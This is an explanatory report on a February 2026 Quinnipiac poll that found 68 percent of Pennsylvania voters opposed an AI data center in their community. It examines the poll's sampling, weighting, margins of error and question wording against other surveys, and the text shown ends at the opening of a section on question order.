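# The February 2026 Quinnipiac Poll on AI Data Centers in Pennsylvania Communities

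## What the poll asked and what it found

In a Quinnipiac University poll released on 25 February 2026, 68 percent of registered voters in Pennsylvania were against having an AI data center built in their community, and 20 percent were in favor. The remaining 12 percent did not know or did not answer. An AI data center is a building or campus of computer servers, with their power supply and cooling, used mainly to train or run artificial intelligence models. By the time of the poll, developers had proposed dozens of data centers in Pennsylvania, and the state's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, wanted more of them.

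The last of the nineteen questions was "Would you support or oppose building an AI data center in your community?" The questionnaire does not define an AI data center. Quinnipiac University's *Would Josh Shapiro Make a Good President?* (2026) reports the following answers by party and sex, in percent.

| | Oppose | Support | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All registered voters | 68 | 20 | 12 |
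| Republicans | 53 | 28 | 19 |
| Independents | 67 | 22 | 11 |
| Democrats | 81 | 12 | 7 |
| Men | 61 | 29 | 10 |
| Women | 75 | 11 | 15 |

(The women's figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

Opponents outnumbered supporters in every group. The percentage opposed exceeded the percentage in support by 25 points among Republicans, 45 among independents and 69 among Democrats. Twenty-nine percent of men would support a data center in their community, compared with 11 percent of women. The release does not break down the results by region, age or education, so it does not show whether people who live near a proposed site answered differently from those who live farther away.

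Quinnipiac, a private university in Connecticut, says that its polling staff work within its Office of Marketing and Communications and that it pays the whole cost of the polling. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the pollsters do not work for political candidates or organizations, so neither a developer nor a campaign group commissioned the question. From 19 to 23 February 2026, interviewers spoke by telephone with 836 self-identified registered voters in Pennsylvania, some of whom will not vote. The margin of error was plus or minus 4.7 percentage points.

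Data centers were a small part of the interview. It began with the race for governor, in which Shapiro led the Republican state treasurer, Stacy Garrity, by 55 to 37 percent, and then covered the state's two senators, President Trump, the economy and immigration. It ended with four questions on state issues, including the one on data centers. On the other three, voters supported a ban on cellphones in schools during the school day by 71 to 20 percent, a rise in the minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour by 66 to 29, and legal recreational marijuana by 56 to 37. Only the cellphone question had a wider margin than the data center question.

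### What an AI data center is

*Map shows growing number of data centers planned across Pennsylvania* (Johansson, 2025) describes a data center as a warehouse-like building of computers that store and process data for services such as cloud storage, streaming and AI. Such buildings are as old as the World Wide Web, but the newer "hyperscale" centers are much larger. *Data center developers want to build in three Pa. communities* (Hall, 2026) reports that hyperscale centers hold thousands of computers and need as much electricity as a small city. Their cooling systems can use hundreds of thousands of gallons of water a day, and some sites have hundreds of backup generators.

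The difference is clearest in power demand. According to *Artificial intelligence*, an overview from the International Energy Agency (IEA), a traditional data center draws 10 to 25 megawatts. A hyperscale AI center can exceed 100 megawatts, using as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households, and the largest one under construction could use as much as 2 million households do. Part of the reason is that AI servers pack far more computing into the same space. By 2027, a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency also found that electricity use rose 50 percent in 2025 at AI-focused data centers, compared with 17 percent at all data centers.

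In practice, the boundary is blurred because many of the large new sites, including Amazon's in Pennsylvania, serve both AI and ordinary cloud computing. Proposals also vary widely in size. In February 2026, developers had plans in Chester County, west of Philadelphia, for a three-story building of 120,000 square feet and for campuses of more than a million square feet.

### Why developers chose Pennsylvania

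Wangda Zuo, an engineering professor at Penn State, told TribLive in 2026 that getting enough power, in the right place and on time, had become one of the biggest constraints on large AI and cloud data centers. Pennsylvania has plenty of energy. It is the country's second-largest producer of natural gas, according to Penn State Extension's *Pennsylvania Data Centers* (2026), and the owner of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is preparing to restart it to supply Microsoft. Ramanan and Morgan, who are critical of the building boom, also attribute it to the state's energy and land in *Data centers are reshaping Pennsylvania's energy landscape* (2026).

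Pennsylvania also attracts data centers because it is close to Northern Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, and has more space at lower cost. The short distance keeps delays in sending data low. Some of the land comes from old industrial sites, such as a former steel plant near Philadelphia where Amazon is building a campus. The state also exempts data centers from tax on the computer equipment they buy, and it removed the cap on that exemption in 2021. The Shapiro administration projects that this could cost the state $2 billion in revenue by 2031, according to Huangpu (2026) in *Pennsylvania's data center boom, by the numbers*.

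### The building plans in February 2026

Amazon had made the largest commitment. In June 2025 the company said it would spend at least $20 billion on campuses in Pennsylvania, starting in Salem Township, in the northeast, and Falls Township, near Philadelphia. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office promised at least 1,250 permanent jobs, plus thousands in construction, in *Governor Josh Shapiro Announces Amazon Plans to Invest $20 Billion in Pennsylvania*. The spending is spread over a decade, so most of it was still to come when Quinnipiac conducted its poll, though work had begun at both sites. The Salem campus is next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant, whose owner, Talen Energy, has an $18 billion contract to supply the campus with up to 1.92 gigawatts through 2042.

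At Homer City, about 50 miles east of Pittsburgh, the owners of a former coal-fired power station were preparing a data center campus with its own gas-fired plant. Fortune (2025) put the cost at $10 billion and the plant's capacity at up to 4.5 gigawatts, enough for about 3 million homes. The project was still at an early stage in February 2026. Axios' *Homer City plant will boost local power supply* (2026) reported at the end of March that the first vertical steel beams were about to go up. Near Carlisle, in the south of the state, another developer planned three campuses costing $15 billion. Middlesex Township's supervisors had rezoned nearly 700 acres of farmland for them at a 7:30 a.m. meeting in May 2025, where four members of the public spoke. Other proposals included 22 buildings on two campuses in Archbald, a borough near Scranton, and a campus on the site of a steel mill in Aliquippa.

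Totals for Pennsylvania data centers vary with the date and with who counted. Hurdle's *AI boom sparks battle over giant data centers in Pennsylvania towns* (2025) reported 21 planned data centers in October 2025. Axios' *Pa. data center development powering through rising concerns* (2025) put the figure at over two dozen by December. In February 2026 the FracTracker Alliance, a nonprofit mapping group, counted 23 proposals for hyperscale centers alone, according to PA Environment Daily's *Montour County Commissioners Vote To Reject Talen Energy's Request* (2026). On 3 March Inside Climate News' *Grassroots Resistance to Data Centers Rises in Pennsylvania* gave a total of 52, including projects in early planning and projects under construction. Later that month Huangpu reported 53 proposed and 52 operating, from a map that Emilia Doda, a physics and computer science graduate from the Scranton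 area, keeps in her own time. By August 2026 the same map showed roughly 80 projects, and builders had started on only five of them, so the fifty or so projects of late February were mostly still at the planning stage.

### The governor's position

Shapiro had backed the industry from early on. He called Amazon's plan the largest private investment in the state's history, and in August 2025 he made the case for the industry by saying, "I do not want China to beat America in this." *Many Pa. residents don't want data centers in their communities* (Huangpu, 2026) reports that remark and also reports that party leaders in the legislature largely supported more building. Joe Pittman, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, wanted "responsible growth" and worried mainly about whether the power supply would keep up.

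Three weeks before the poll, in his budget address of 3 February 2026, Governor Shapiro proposed standards for data center developers called GRID (Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development). According to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Unveils 2026–27 Budget Proposal to Keep Doing What's Working*, a developer would have to bring its own power or pay for new generation, deal openly with residents, hire and train local workers, and conserve water. In return, it would get faster permits and access to tax incentives. The standards were voluntary, so a company that ignored them could still apply to build, but without the state's help.

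Shapiro said in the speech that Pennsylvanians had "real concerns" about data centers, adding, "And so do I." Environmental groups were unpersuaded. The Allegheny Front's *Pa. Gov. Josh Shapiro wants more data centers* (2026) quotes a statement by Megan McDonough of Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against data centers, calling it "outlandishly paradoxical" to name affordability and data centers as priorities together. Shapiro was still recruiting developers in February but changed his policy later in the year.

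Some other politicians wanted to slow them down. That month Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator, sought co-sponsors for a three-year moratorium on building hyperscale centers. Bill Gaughan, a Democratic county commissioner in Lackawanna County, urged Shapiro in an open letter to support a moratorium. Jamie Walsh, a Republican state representative who opposed a project in his own district, was preparing bills to regulate the industry. By early February, the Pennsylvania and New Jersey legislatures together had almost 30 bills that mentioned data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gov. Josh Shapiro says he'll prevent data center developers from 'saddling' Pennsylvanians* (2026).

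### The first local disputes

Townships, boroughs and counties decide whether to allow data centers at particular sites, and several had already turned developers away. In September 2025 the commissioners of Hampden Township, near Harrisburg, voted unanimously against allowing data centers in office parks, after about 300 residents signed a petition. The same month a developer in Blakely, near Scranton, dropped a plan after protests. In Archbald, residents warned that the ground above a network of old mine shafts might give way under the buildings, as Spotlight PA (2026) reported.

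The biggest dispute was in Montour County, in central Pennsylvania, where Talen Energy had asked the county to rezone more than 800 acres of farmland next to its gas-fired power plant. The land was for Amazon data centers, which opponents worked out from public records and LinkedIn profiles before Talen confirmed it, according to The Star's *Local regulators deny rezoning request for Pennsylvania data center development* (2026). About 3,000 people signed a petition against the rezoning, roughly a sixth of the county's population. The three county commissioners unanimously rejected the rezoning on 10 February 2026, nine days before Quinnipiac's first interviews. Their chair, Rebecca Dressler, said Talen had not shown that the benefits outweighed the harms, and Talen replied that it still meant to build in the county, according to Inside Climate News' *Pennsylvania County Denies Rezoning Plan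 That Would Have Allowed a Data Center*.

Chester County had its own disputes over data centers during the polling period. In East Vincent Township, a developer wanted to build 1.3 million square feet of data centers on the grounds of Pennhurst, a former state hospital. The township's planning commission recommended rejecting the plan the week the poll began. Levy (2026), who covered one of the township's meetings for the Associated Press, wrote that developers were increasingly losing such fights across the country. On 23 February, the last day of interviewing, the supervisors of North Coventry Township voted 3–2 against a proposed 120,000-square-foot data center before its developer had filed an application. About 100 residents attended and booed when the supervisors discussed postponing the vote. The developer told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it would look elsewhere (*North Coventry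 residents and leaders reject data center plan*, 2026).

Some of the voters Quinnipiac interviewed by phone that week had probably heard about these cases, but it did not ask them whether they had.

### The first press coverage

Quinnipiac put the data center result last in its text, under a headline about Shapiro's presidential prospects and the cellphone ban. In an accompanying comment, Tim Malloy, the university's polling analyst, said AI might be the future, but voters' answer to building the physical infrastructure was "Not in my backyard."

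Most early reports followed that order. City & State PA's *Quinnipiac Poll* led with the governor's race and ended with the 68 percent figure and Malloy's remark. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Josh Shapiro's presidential prospects and John Fetterman's eye-popping numbers* (2026) listed the poll's highlights but left out data centers.

*Quinnipiac poll takes pulse of Pennsylvania voters*, from CBS News' Pittsburgh station, gave data centers much more room, putting them in the headline and at the start of the story. It reported a "bold 'no'" from voters, who opposed having one in their community by "nearly 70% to 20%." That rounding is fair for broadcast, but the figures to cite are 68% and 20%. The station also said all political parties agreed. Opposition did lead in every party, but it was 28 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. In the same report, Malloy said more Democrats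 than Republicans were against the idea, though he still saw a "rare moment" of closeness between them. He called the result "a pretty big indictment of something that is coming down the road."

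## How the voters were sampled and how precise the figures are

Quinnipiac reached its 836 voters by dialing random telephone numbers, then weighted their answers to match the make-up of Pennsylvania's population. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology* describes the general procedure, and technical notes on two other Pennsylvania surveys, from September 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025) and July 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), give the details. Both surveys used the same calling procedure, so the February poll almost certainly did too. Their weighting differed, so it is unclear exactly how the February figures were weighted.

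### Calling and interviewing

In random digit dialing, a computer generates telephone numbers instead of taking them from a directory, so unlisted numbers are as likely to be called as listed ones. People cannot volunteer, and Quinnipiac University says so to those who ask to take part. If they could, campaigners would probably be the first to sign up for a poll on a subject like data centers.

Quinnipiac buys phone numbers from Dynata, a company that supplies survey samples, and calls both landlines and cell phones. More than half of Americans have only a cell phone, so a poll of landlines alone would miss them. In July 2026, 766 of the 895 interviews were on cell phones. The method leaves out people with no phone and tends to miss residents who moved to Pennsylvania and kept a cell number from another state.

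On a landline, the interviewer asks for the adult in the household who has the next birthday, because otherwise the sample would contain too many of the people who usually answer the phone. A live interviewer can apply this rule, but some people answer less candidly when speaking to one. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* makes this point about people who voted for a losing candidate or did not vote. Supporting or opposing a data center carries little stigma, so the effect on this question was probably small.

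Quinnipiac conducted both of the other Pennsylvania surveys only in English, although it offers Spanish in its national polls. If the February poll was also only in English, voters who speak only Spanish could not take part.

Interviewers call from 5 to 9 p.m. on weekdays and for additional hours on weekends, and they try each unanswered number at least three times. The February interviews ran from a Thursday to the following Monday. Repeated calls reach people who work late or were out the first time, but do little to include people who never answer unknown numbers or refuse to be interviewed. The release gives no response rate.

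Quinnipiac asks respondents whether they are registered to vote and does not check their answers against the state's records. It interviews adults whether or not they are registered, because the Census figures it uses for weighting describe the whole adult population. It then reports the answers of those who say they are registered. Some of them will be mistaken, or will falsely claim to be registered because it sounds better.

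Other pollsters start from a list of voters. Franklin & Marshall College (2026) interviewed 834 registered Pennsylvania voters between 18 February and 1 March, using a sample from the data company Aristotle and notifying everyone in it by mail. Pollsters using this method largely know who is registered, but they need the list's contact details to be current. Random dialing doesn't require those details, but it leaves more doubt about who is registered.

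### Weighting

Weighting makes some answers count more than others. If a group makes up 10 percent of the people interviewed but 20 percent of the population, each member's answers count double. In September 2025 the Quinnipiac University Poll weighted its Pennsylvania sample by county, gender, age, education and race, using Census data. It also adjusted for whether people had a landline, a cell phone or both, since a person with both has two chances of getting a call.

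The Quinnipiac University Poll added two political weights, party identification and the result of the 2024 presidential election, at some point between the end of September 2025 and the middle of May 2026. It used both in a national survey of 14–18 May (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The February poll falls inside that period, but its release does not list the weights, and Quinnipiac says in its general description only that it "may" use party and past vote. Without confirmation from Quinnipiac, there is therefore no basis for describing the 68 percent as weighted to party or to the 2024 vote.

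The difference could matter because Republicans have become less likely to answer surveys. According to Pew Research Center, many polls underestimated support for Donald Trump in 2016, 2020 and 2024, and demographic weights alone did not fix the problem. Republicans were also the party group least opposed to a local data center, so if the February sample had too few of them, it overstated opposition.

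That error is probably small. Judging by the party columns in Quinnipiac University's release, Republicans made up about 32 percent of the weighted February sample, compared with 34 percent in both September 2025 and July 2026. Applying July's party mix to February's answers changes the statewide result from 68–20 to about 67–21. No mix of the three party groups could reverse the result, because opponents led in all of them, by 53–28 even among Republicans.

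Pew found similarly small effects when it added past vote to its own weights. Of 184 estimates in two of its surveys, 182 moved by one point or less. But Pew had already weighted those surveys by party, and it warns that pollsters using other methods may see larger changes. Quinnipiac also has to rely on people's memories of how they voted, because it calls a fresh sample by telephone, while Pew asks most members of its regular panel soon after an election.

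Quinnipiac weights by party identification using benchmarks from its own recent polls, so if those polls reached too few Republicans, the Republican benchmark will be too low. There is also no single correct benchmark. *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (Morris, 2026) shows that Republicans make up 28 percent of adults in national Pew data, or 43 percent if independents who say they lean Republican are included.

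Quinnipiac asks voters, "Generally speaking, do you consider yourself a Republican, a Democrat, an Independent, or what?" The 53 percent figure therefore describes people who call themselves Republicans, while those who only lean Republican are among the independents.

Weighting can correct only for the characteristics it includes, and none of the weights, old or new, adjust for how closely people follow local disputes. People who agree to a long political interview may follow these disputes more closely than people of the same age, education and party who hang up.

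### Margin of error and effective sample size

The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who was sampled. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, if a pollster repeated the same survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. This holds only if chance is the sole source of error. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, the formula is:

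margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the percentage written as a fraction and n is the number of interviews. Pollsters usually publish the margin for p = 0.5, where it is widest. With 836 interviews, that margin is 3.4 points.

Quinnipiac published 4.7 points because it included the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate. Variance is the square of the standard error, and the margin is proportional to the standard error. The design effect is therefore the square of the ratio between the two margins:

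design effect = (4.7 ÷ 3.39)² ≈ 1.9

Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the size of simple random sample that would be equally precise:

effective sample size = 836 ÷ 1.92 ≈ 435

The 836 interviews were thus about as informative as 435 from a perfect random draw, though the exact number could be anywhere from about 426 to 444 because Quinnipiac rounds its margin of error to one decimal place. The poll loses precision mainly because of uneven weights. When some people's answers count two or three times as much as others', the result depends more on those few people.

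A design effect of 1.9 is not unusual. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 1,156 adults nationwide the same month and reported a margin of error of 3.9 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.8.

Comparing the February 2026 margin of error directly with older Quinnipiac margins overstates how much precision the polls lost. In April 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) reported a margin of 2.6 points for 1,407 voters, which is the figure for a simple random sample with no design effect. By that method, the February 2026 margin would have been 3.4 points.

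The 4.7-point margin of error applies to results near 50 percent. For the 68 percent opposed, the margin is 4.4 points, which gives a range of roughly 64 to 72 percent. For the 20 percent in support, it is 3.8 points, which gives a range of roughly 16 to 24 percent.

### The margin of the lead

The lead, meaning the percentage opposed minus the percentage in support, was 48 points. Its margin is wider than that of either percentage, because a voter who switches from opposing to supporting changes the lead twice over. If a is the share opposed, b the share in support and n the effective sample size, then:

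margin of the lead = 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²) ÷ n)

For February, the margin of error on the 48-point lead is 1.96 × √((0.68 + 0.20 − 0.48²) ÷ 435), or 7.6 points, which gives a range of about 40 to 56. Doubling the published margin, a common shortcut, gives 9.4 points. That shortcut works for a close race with few undecided voters, but it gives too wide a margin for a result this lopsided.

The same formulas give approximate margins of error for the groups in the poll. Quinnipiac supplies the official margins on request. The estimates below assume that Republicans and Democrats each made up a third of the sample, independents a quarter, and men and women half each. They also assume that the design effect was the same in every group.

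| | Percent opposed | Lead for opposition, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All registered voters | 68 ± 4.4 | 48 ± 7.6 |
| Republicans | 53 ± 8.1 | 25 ± 14.1 |
| Independents | 67 ± 8.8 | 45 ± 15.6 |
| Democrats | 81 ± 6.4 | 69 ± 11.0 |
| Men | 61 ± 6.5 | 32 ± 11.9 |
| Women | 75 ± 5.8 | 64 ± 8.9 |

The Republican figures need the most careful wording. A third of the 836 interviews is about 279, equivalent to a simple random sample of 145. The 53 percent opposed could then represent anywhere from 45 to 61 percent of Republican voters. If exactly half of them were opposed, a sample of this size would still produce 53 percent or more about one time in four. The poll therefore does not establish that most of Pennsylvania's Republican voters opposed a data center in their community, only that most of those interviewed did. It is safe to say that more Republican voters opposed one than supported one,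 since even the low end of the range for the lead has opponents 11 points ahead.

This conclusion does not depend much on the assumptions. AP-NORC published separate margins for its party groups, including 6.1 points for 406 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents. Those margins imply design effects from about 1.6 to 2.0, which would put the margin on Quinnipiac's 53 percent between about 7.3 and 8.3 points. Even with no design effect, the margin would be 5.9 points, and the interval would still include figures below 50 percent.

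### How large an error would overturn the result

Sampling error cannot account for opponents' 48-point statewide lead, and any other error would have to be very large to erase it. The poll would have to overstate opposition by 18 points for the true figure to be half of voters. For the two sides to be tied at 44 percent, with the same 12 percent undecided, the poll would have to overstate opposition by 24 points and understate support by as much. If all the undecided voters came down in favor, opponents would still lead 68–32.

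Refusals could have turned a true 44–44 split into Quinnipiac's 68–20 result only if opponents were 3.4 times as likely as supporters to complete the interview. The data center question came last, so people could hardly have accepted or declined the call because of it.

The polling aggregator poliagg puts the average error of Quinnipiac's election polls at 3.7 points in 2024, based on three polls, and at 3.4 points in 2016, based on eleven. In both years the errors were almost entirely in the Democrats' favor. The averages for 2014 and 2018 were slightly above 4 points, with little lean toward either party. These figures cover races in various states, and poliagg is a minor source, so they are a rough guide to Pennsylvania at best. Even so, the February lead is more than eleven times the largest of these averages. If the 2024 figure is an error in the lead, one side's voters would need to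 be only about 8 percent more likely to respond than the other's to produce it in an evenly matched race.

Quinnipiac University's *Quinnipiac Poll Signature Experience offers students valuable perspectives, insights* gives a more flattering account of the poll's performance in 2024, crediting it with showing for months that the national popular vote would be very close. That claim doesn't cover the poll's accuracy in individual states.

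The most recent test in Pennsylvania is the governor's race of November 2026. Quinnipiac's February survey had Shapiro ahead of Garrity by 18 points. On 7 October, *PA Governor's Race* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) had him ahead 59 to 34 percent among likely voters. *Josh Shapiro wins second term as Pennsylvania governor* (Couloumbis and White, 2026) reported that he won easily on 3 November. The October poll is the fairer test because it was closer to election day and limited to likely voters. But many different margins would count as an easy win, so the outcome confirms the direction of the polls more than their precision.

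Comparing polls with election results is an imperfect way to judge the accuracy of a question about data centers. It can overstate the error, because election polls can also misjudge who will turn out, while the February question was about registered voters whether or not they vote. It can also understate the error. Most people asked about a race for governor are choosing between two named candidates who will be on the ballot, but many of those asked about an AI data center may never have considered one, so their answers could depend more on how the interviewer put the question.

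## What the wording of the question measured

Quinnipiac asked about data centers in one 13-word sentence that did not describe the building, so each voter had to imagine one. Other pollsters asked similar questions in different words around the same time, and a few tested different wordings on parts of the same sample. Their results give a rough idea of how much the 68 percent depends on the wording.

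### "AI data center"

Some voters may not have known what a data center is. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) describes an online poll of 2,093 American adults that Public First conducted for POLITICO in January 2026. About a quarter did not know what a data center is or were wrong about its main function. Fifteen percent chose answers such as a factory for phones and computers. Pew Research Center (2026) avoided this problem in its survey by telling respondents that data centers are buildings full of computer equipment for streaming, AI, online banking and other uses. Quinnipiac gave no such explanation, so some of its respondents may have reacted mainly to the name.

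The name included "AI", which many Americans distrust. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports a split-sample test of how much mentioning AI matters, in which random parts of the sample got different versions of a question. The company surveyed 2,702 registered voters nationwide online from 3 to 7 April 2026, with a margin of error of 2 points. One version of the question described data centers as powering technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI)", and the other described them as storing information and processing data, with no mention of AI.

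Mentioning AI made little difference. Among respondents who read the AI version, 55 percent opposed building data centers in the United States and 35 percent supported it. Among those who read the version that didn't mention AI, 51 percent were opposed and 37 percent were in favor. The two versions gave almost the same results when the question was about the respondent's local area or property near their home. If half the sample read each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so even the 4-point gap in opposition nationally could be due to chance.

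Quinnipiac would therefore probably have found similar opposition without the word "AI", although it used the word more prominently, as part of the building's name. Opinions about AI could still have influenced the answers, because by April 2026 many people probably associated data centers with AI whether or not a pollster mentioned it. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran an experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities, but that their answers on data centers were a judgment on the AI industry.

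Another survey casts some doubt on that conclusion. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), frequent users of AI were much less pessimistic about its effect on the country than people who never used it. Yet 60 percent of frequent users opposed new data centers in their area, compared with 64 percent of non-users.

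### "Your community"

People differ in what they count as their community. *Maps in People's Heads*, a Canadian study, asked respondents to draw theirs on a map and found that they thought of the people and places they had regular contact with. Pennsylvania voters could have had in mind anything from a few streets to most of a county.

Distance made much more difference than AI in the Change Research survey. The company had also asked about all three distances in March and December 2025. The table gives the percentage opposed, with the percentage in support in parentheses.

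| | In the United States | In the local area | Near the respondent's home |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 14 (65) | 26 (51) | 40 (37) |
| December 2025 | 42 (45) | 52 (36) | 64 (23) |
| April 2026 | 53 (36) | 65 (25–26) | 73–74 (17–18) |

Opposition to building data centers, whether in the country or in the local area, rose by 39 points between March 2025 and April 2026. Opposition to local construction was 12 points higher than opposition to construction in the country in March 2025, 10 points higher in December and 12 points higher in April. People became much more hostile to data centers in general, but their extra reluctance to have one locally stayed about the same. In April, 53 to 55 percent of Republicans and 73 to 76 percent of Democrats opposed local construction, similar to Quinnipiac's 53 and 81 percent in Pennsylvania.

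Quinnipiac's "in your community" is closest to Change Research's "local area". Some voters may instead have pictured a data center near their own home, which drew 8 or 9 points more opposition. This ambiguity could have moved Quinnipiac's result by several points, but not enough to change which side was ahead.

Comparisons between pollsters are a weaker guide to the effect of distance, because other differences between their polls can easily outweigh it. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* compared three pollsters' questions, about a data center "in their area", "in their community" and "within 10 miles of your home", and found less support the closer the site sounded. But POLITICO's January poll asked about a site within three miles of home and found 37 percent in support and 28 percent opposed.

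In August 2026, six in ten likely Pennsylvania voters opposed building AI data centers in the United States, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026). That result is not comparable with the 68 percent because the question was about the whole country.

### "Support or oppose"

Quinnipiac offered only two answers and did not ask how strongly people felt, so its count of opponents combines voters with mild doubts and voters ready to sue the developer.

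Three national surveys did measure how strongly people felt. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, 48 percent strongly. Only 7 percent were strongly in favor. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found 65 percent opposed in June, 45 percent strongly, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 61 percent opposed in June and July, 44 percent strongly. In each survey, roughly seven in ten opponents were strongly opposed. If the same was true in Pennsylvania, a little under half of registered voters there were strongly opposed in February, but Quinnipiac has no figure for this.

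Supporters of data centers may be less committed than opponents. Christopher Borick, a political scientist at Muhlenberg College in Pennsylvania, told Plautz and Marshall that this seemed to be the case from what he had seen in the northeast of the state.

Quinnipiac's question also had no neutral answer. In POLITICO's January poll, 36 percent neither supported nor opposed a data center within three miles of their home, and in Annenberg's summer survey, 25 percent chose the middle answer. Only 12 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Some of the rest probably leaned only slightly and would have chosen a neutral answer if the interviewer had offered one.

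### Facts and conditions the question left out

Quinnipiac did not mention a project, a size, a power source, tax payments or any effect on electric bills. Surveys that included such details got very different answers.

Telling respondents how much water and electricity data centers use seems to raise opposition. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,247 registered voters from December 2025. Respondents first read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in one month. More than 60 percent then opposed a "hyperscale" center in their local area, well above what other online polls found that month. Some respondents also read comparisons with golf courses, swimming pools or homes, but these made little difference to their answers.

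Higher bills have a similar effect. POLITICO's pollsters asked people who were open to a local data center whether they would still support it if it added $25 a month to their energy bill. Only 39 percent said they would, and 48 percent were opposed.

Support is higher when the question says the data center will meet certain conditions. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a July survey for an advocacy group that wants AI regulation, described a data center that would disclose its electricity use, pay for its power infrastructure and go through a public review. Fifty-eight percent of voters would allow it and 24 percent would stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) found that 57 percent would keep out a local data center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent would if it had safety rules. In Global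 Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a survey for the clean energy campaign group Climate Power, voters opposed a local data center by 44 to 35 percent but favored one by 31 points if it ran on clean energy.

These results probably overstate how many people a developer could win over. Each sponsor campaigns for the kind of condition it tested, and respondents had to assume that the developer would keep its word. ARI also asked whether people would "allow" a project, which is easier to agree to than supporting it. Even so, some of the opposition in Quinnipiac's poll was probably conditional. Shapiro's GRID standards included similar promises, but Quinnipiac did not mention them, so the 68 percent does not measure opinion of data centers that meet them.

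The National Security Institute asked people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate it would take to change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent said they would need more than $1 million.

### Why the Emerson survey found less opposition

Emerson College Polling surveyed 2,000 Pennsylvania adults from 19 to 23 November 2025, three months before Quinnipiac's interviews. It found that 38 percent supported building data centers in Pennsylvania, 35 percent opposed it, and 27 percent were neutral or had no opinion. When asked about building them in or near their own community, 34 percent supported it, 42 percent opposed it, and 24 percent were neutral or had no opinion. Quinnipiac's figure for local opposition was 26 points higher than Emerson's.

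*Skynet in Scranton* (Trende, 2025), an article on the sponsor's website, reports Emerson's results differently, putting opposition at 48 percent for the state and 55 percent for the community. Those percentages follow from Emerson's own figures if the neutral answers are left out. The Emerson figure comparable to Quinnipiac's 68 percent is 42 percent, which includes the neutral answers in the total.

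The surveys differed in at least seven ways.

| | Emerson | Quinnipiac | Effect on the 26-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral answer | Yes | No | Perhaps 10 points, very uncertain |
| Date | November 2025 | February 2026 | About 5 to 10 points |
| Respondents | Adults | Registered voters | Probably small |
| Building | "Data centers" | "AI data center" | Probably small |
| Location | In or near the community | In the community | Unknown |
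| Method | Online and text message | Live telephone interview | Unknown |
| Sponsor | RealClearPolitics Institute of News & Information | Quinnipiac itself | Unknown, probably small |

The estimate for the neutral answer comes from two online surveys of registered voters nationwide in December 2025. Emerson College Polling's *Voters Favor “Moderates” in 2028 Matchups* (2025) found 42 percent opposed to data centers in or near their community, 33 percent in support and 25 percent neutral. A few days earlier, Change Research had found opposition 10 points higher, at 52 percent, and support at 36 percent, which leaves 12 percent who took neither side.

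That estimate is rough because pollsters also differ in other ways. In April 2026, Change Research and Global Strategy Group both surveyed registered voters online. Change Research found 65 percent opposed to local data centers, while Global Strategy Group found 44 percent opposed and 22 percent unsure. The larger share of unsure voters in the second survey cannot explain the whole 21-point gap.

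Emerson's December survey also suggests that interviewing adults rather than registered voters makes little difference. Its results for voters nationwide were almost identical to those for Pennsylvania adults a month earlier. This evidence is only indirect, because one survey covered the whole country and the other a single state.

Repeated questions help show how much opinion moved in three months. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that opposition in Heatmap Pro's polls, which kept the same wording, rose from 42 percent in August 2025 to 51 percent in February 2026, or between 4 and 5 points every three months. Change Research's local figure rose faster, by 13 points from December to April, or about 10 points in three months. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that opposition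 in its own polls rose 21 points from December to July, or 9 points every three months, though the later poll was of likely voters.

The passage of time and the neutral answer together could account for 15 to 20 of the 26 points, and chance could add or remove about 5. That leaves little to explain, but the estimates are too rough to show how much the telephone interviews contributed. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask comparable samples the same question by telephone and online. The two surveys don't establish that opposition in Pennsylvania rose by 26 points in three months.

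### The order of the questions

A question-order effect occurs when earlier questions in an interview change how people answer later ones. An earlier question can bring a subject to mind, or people may try to stay consistent with what they just said.

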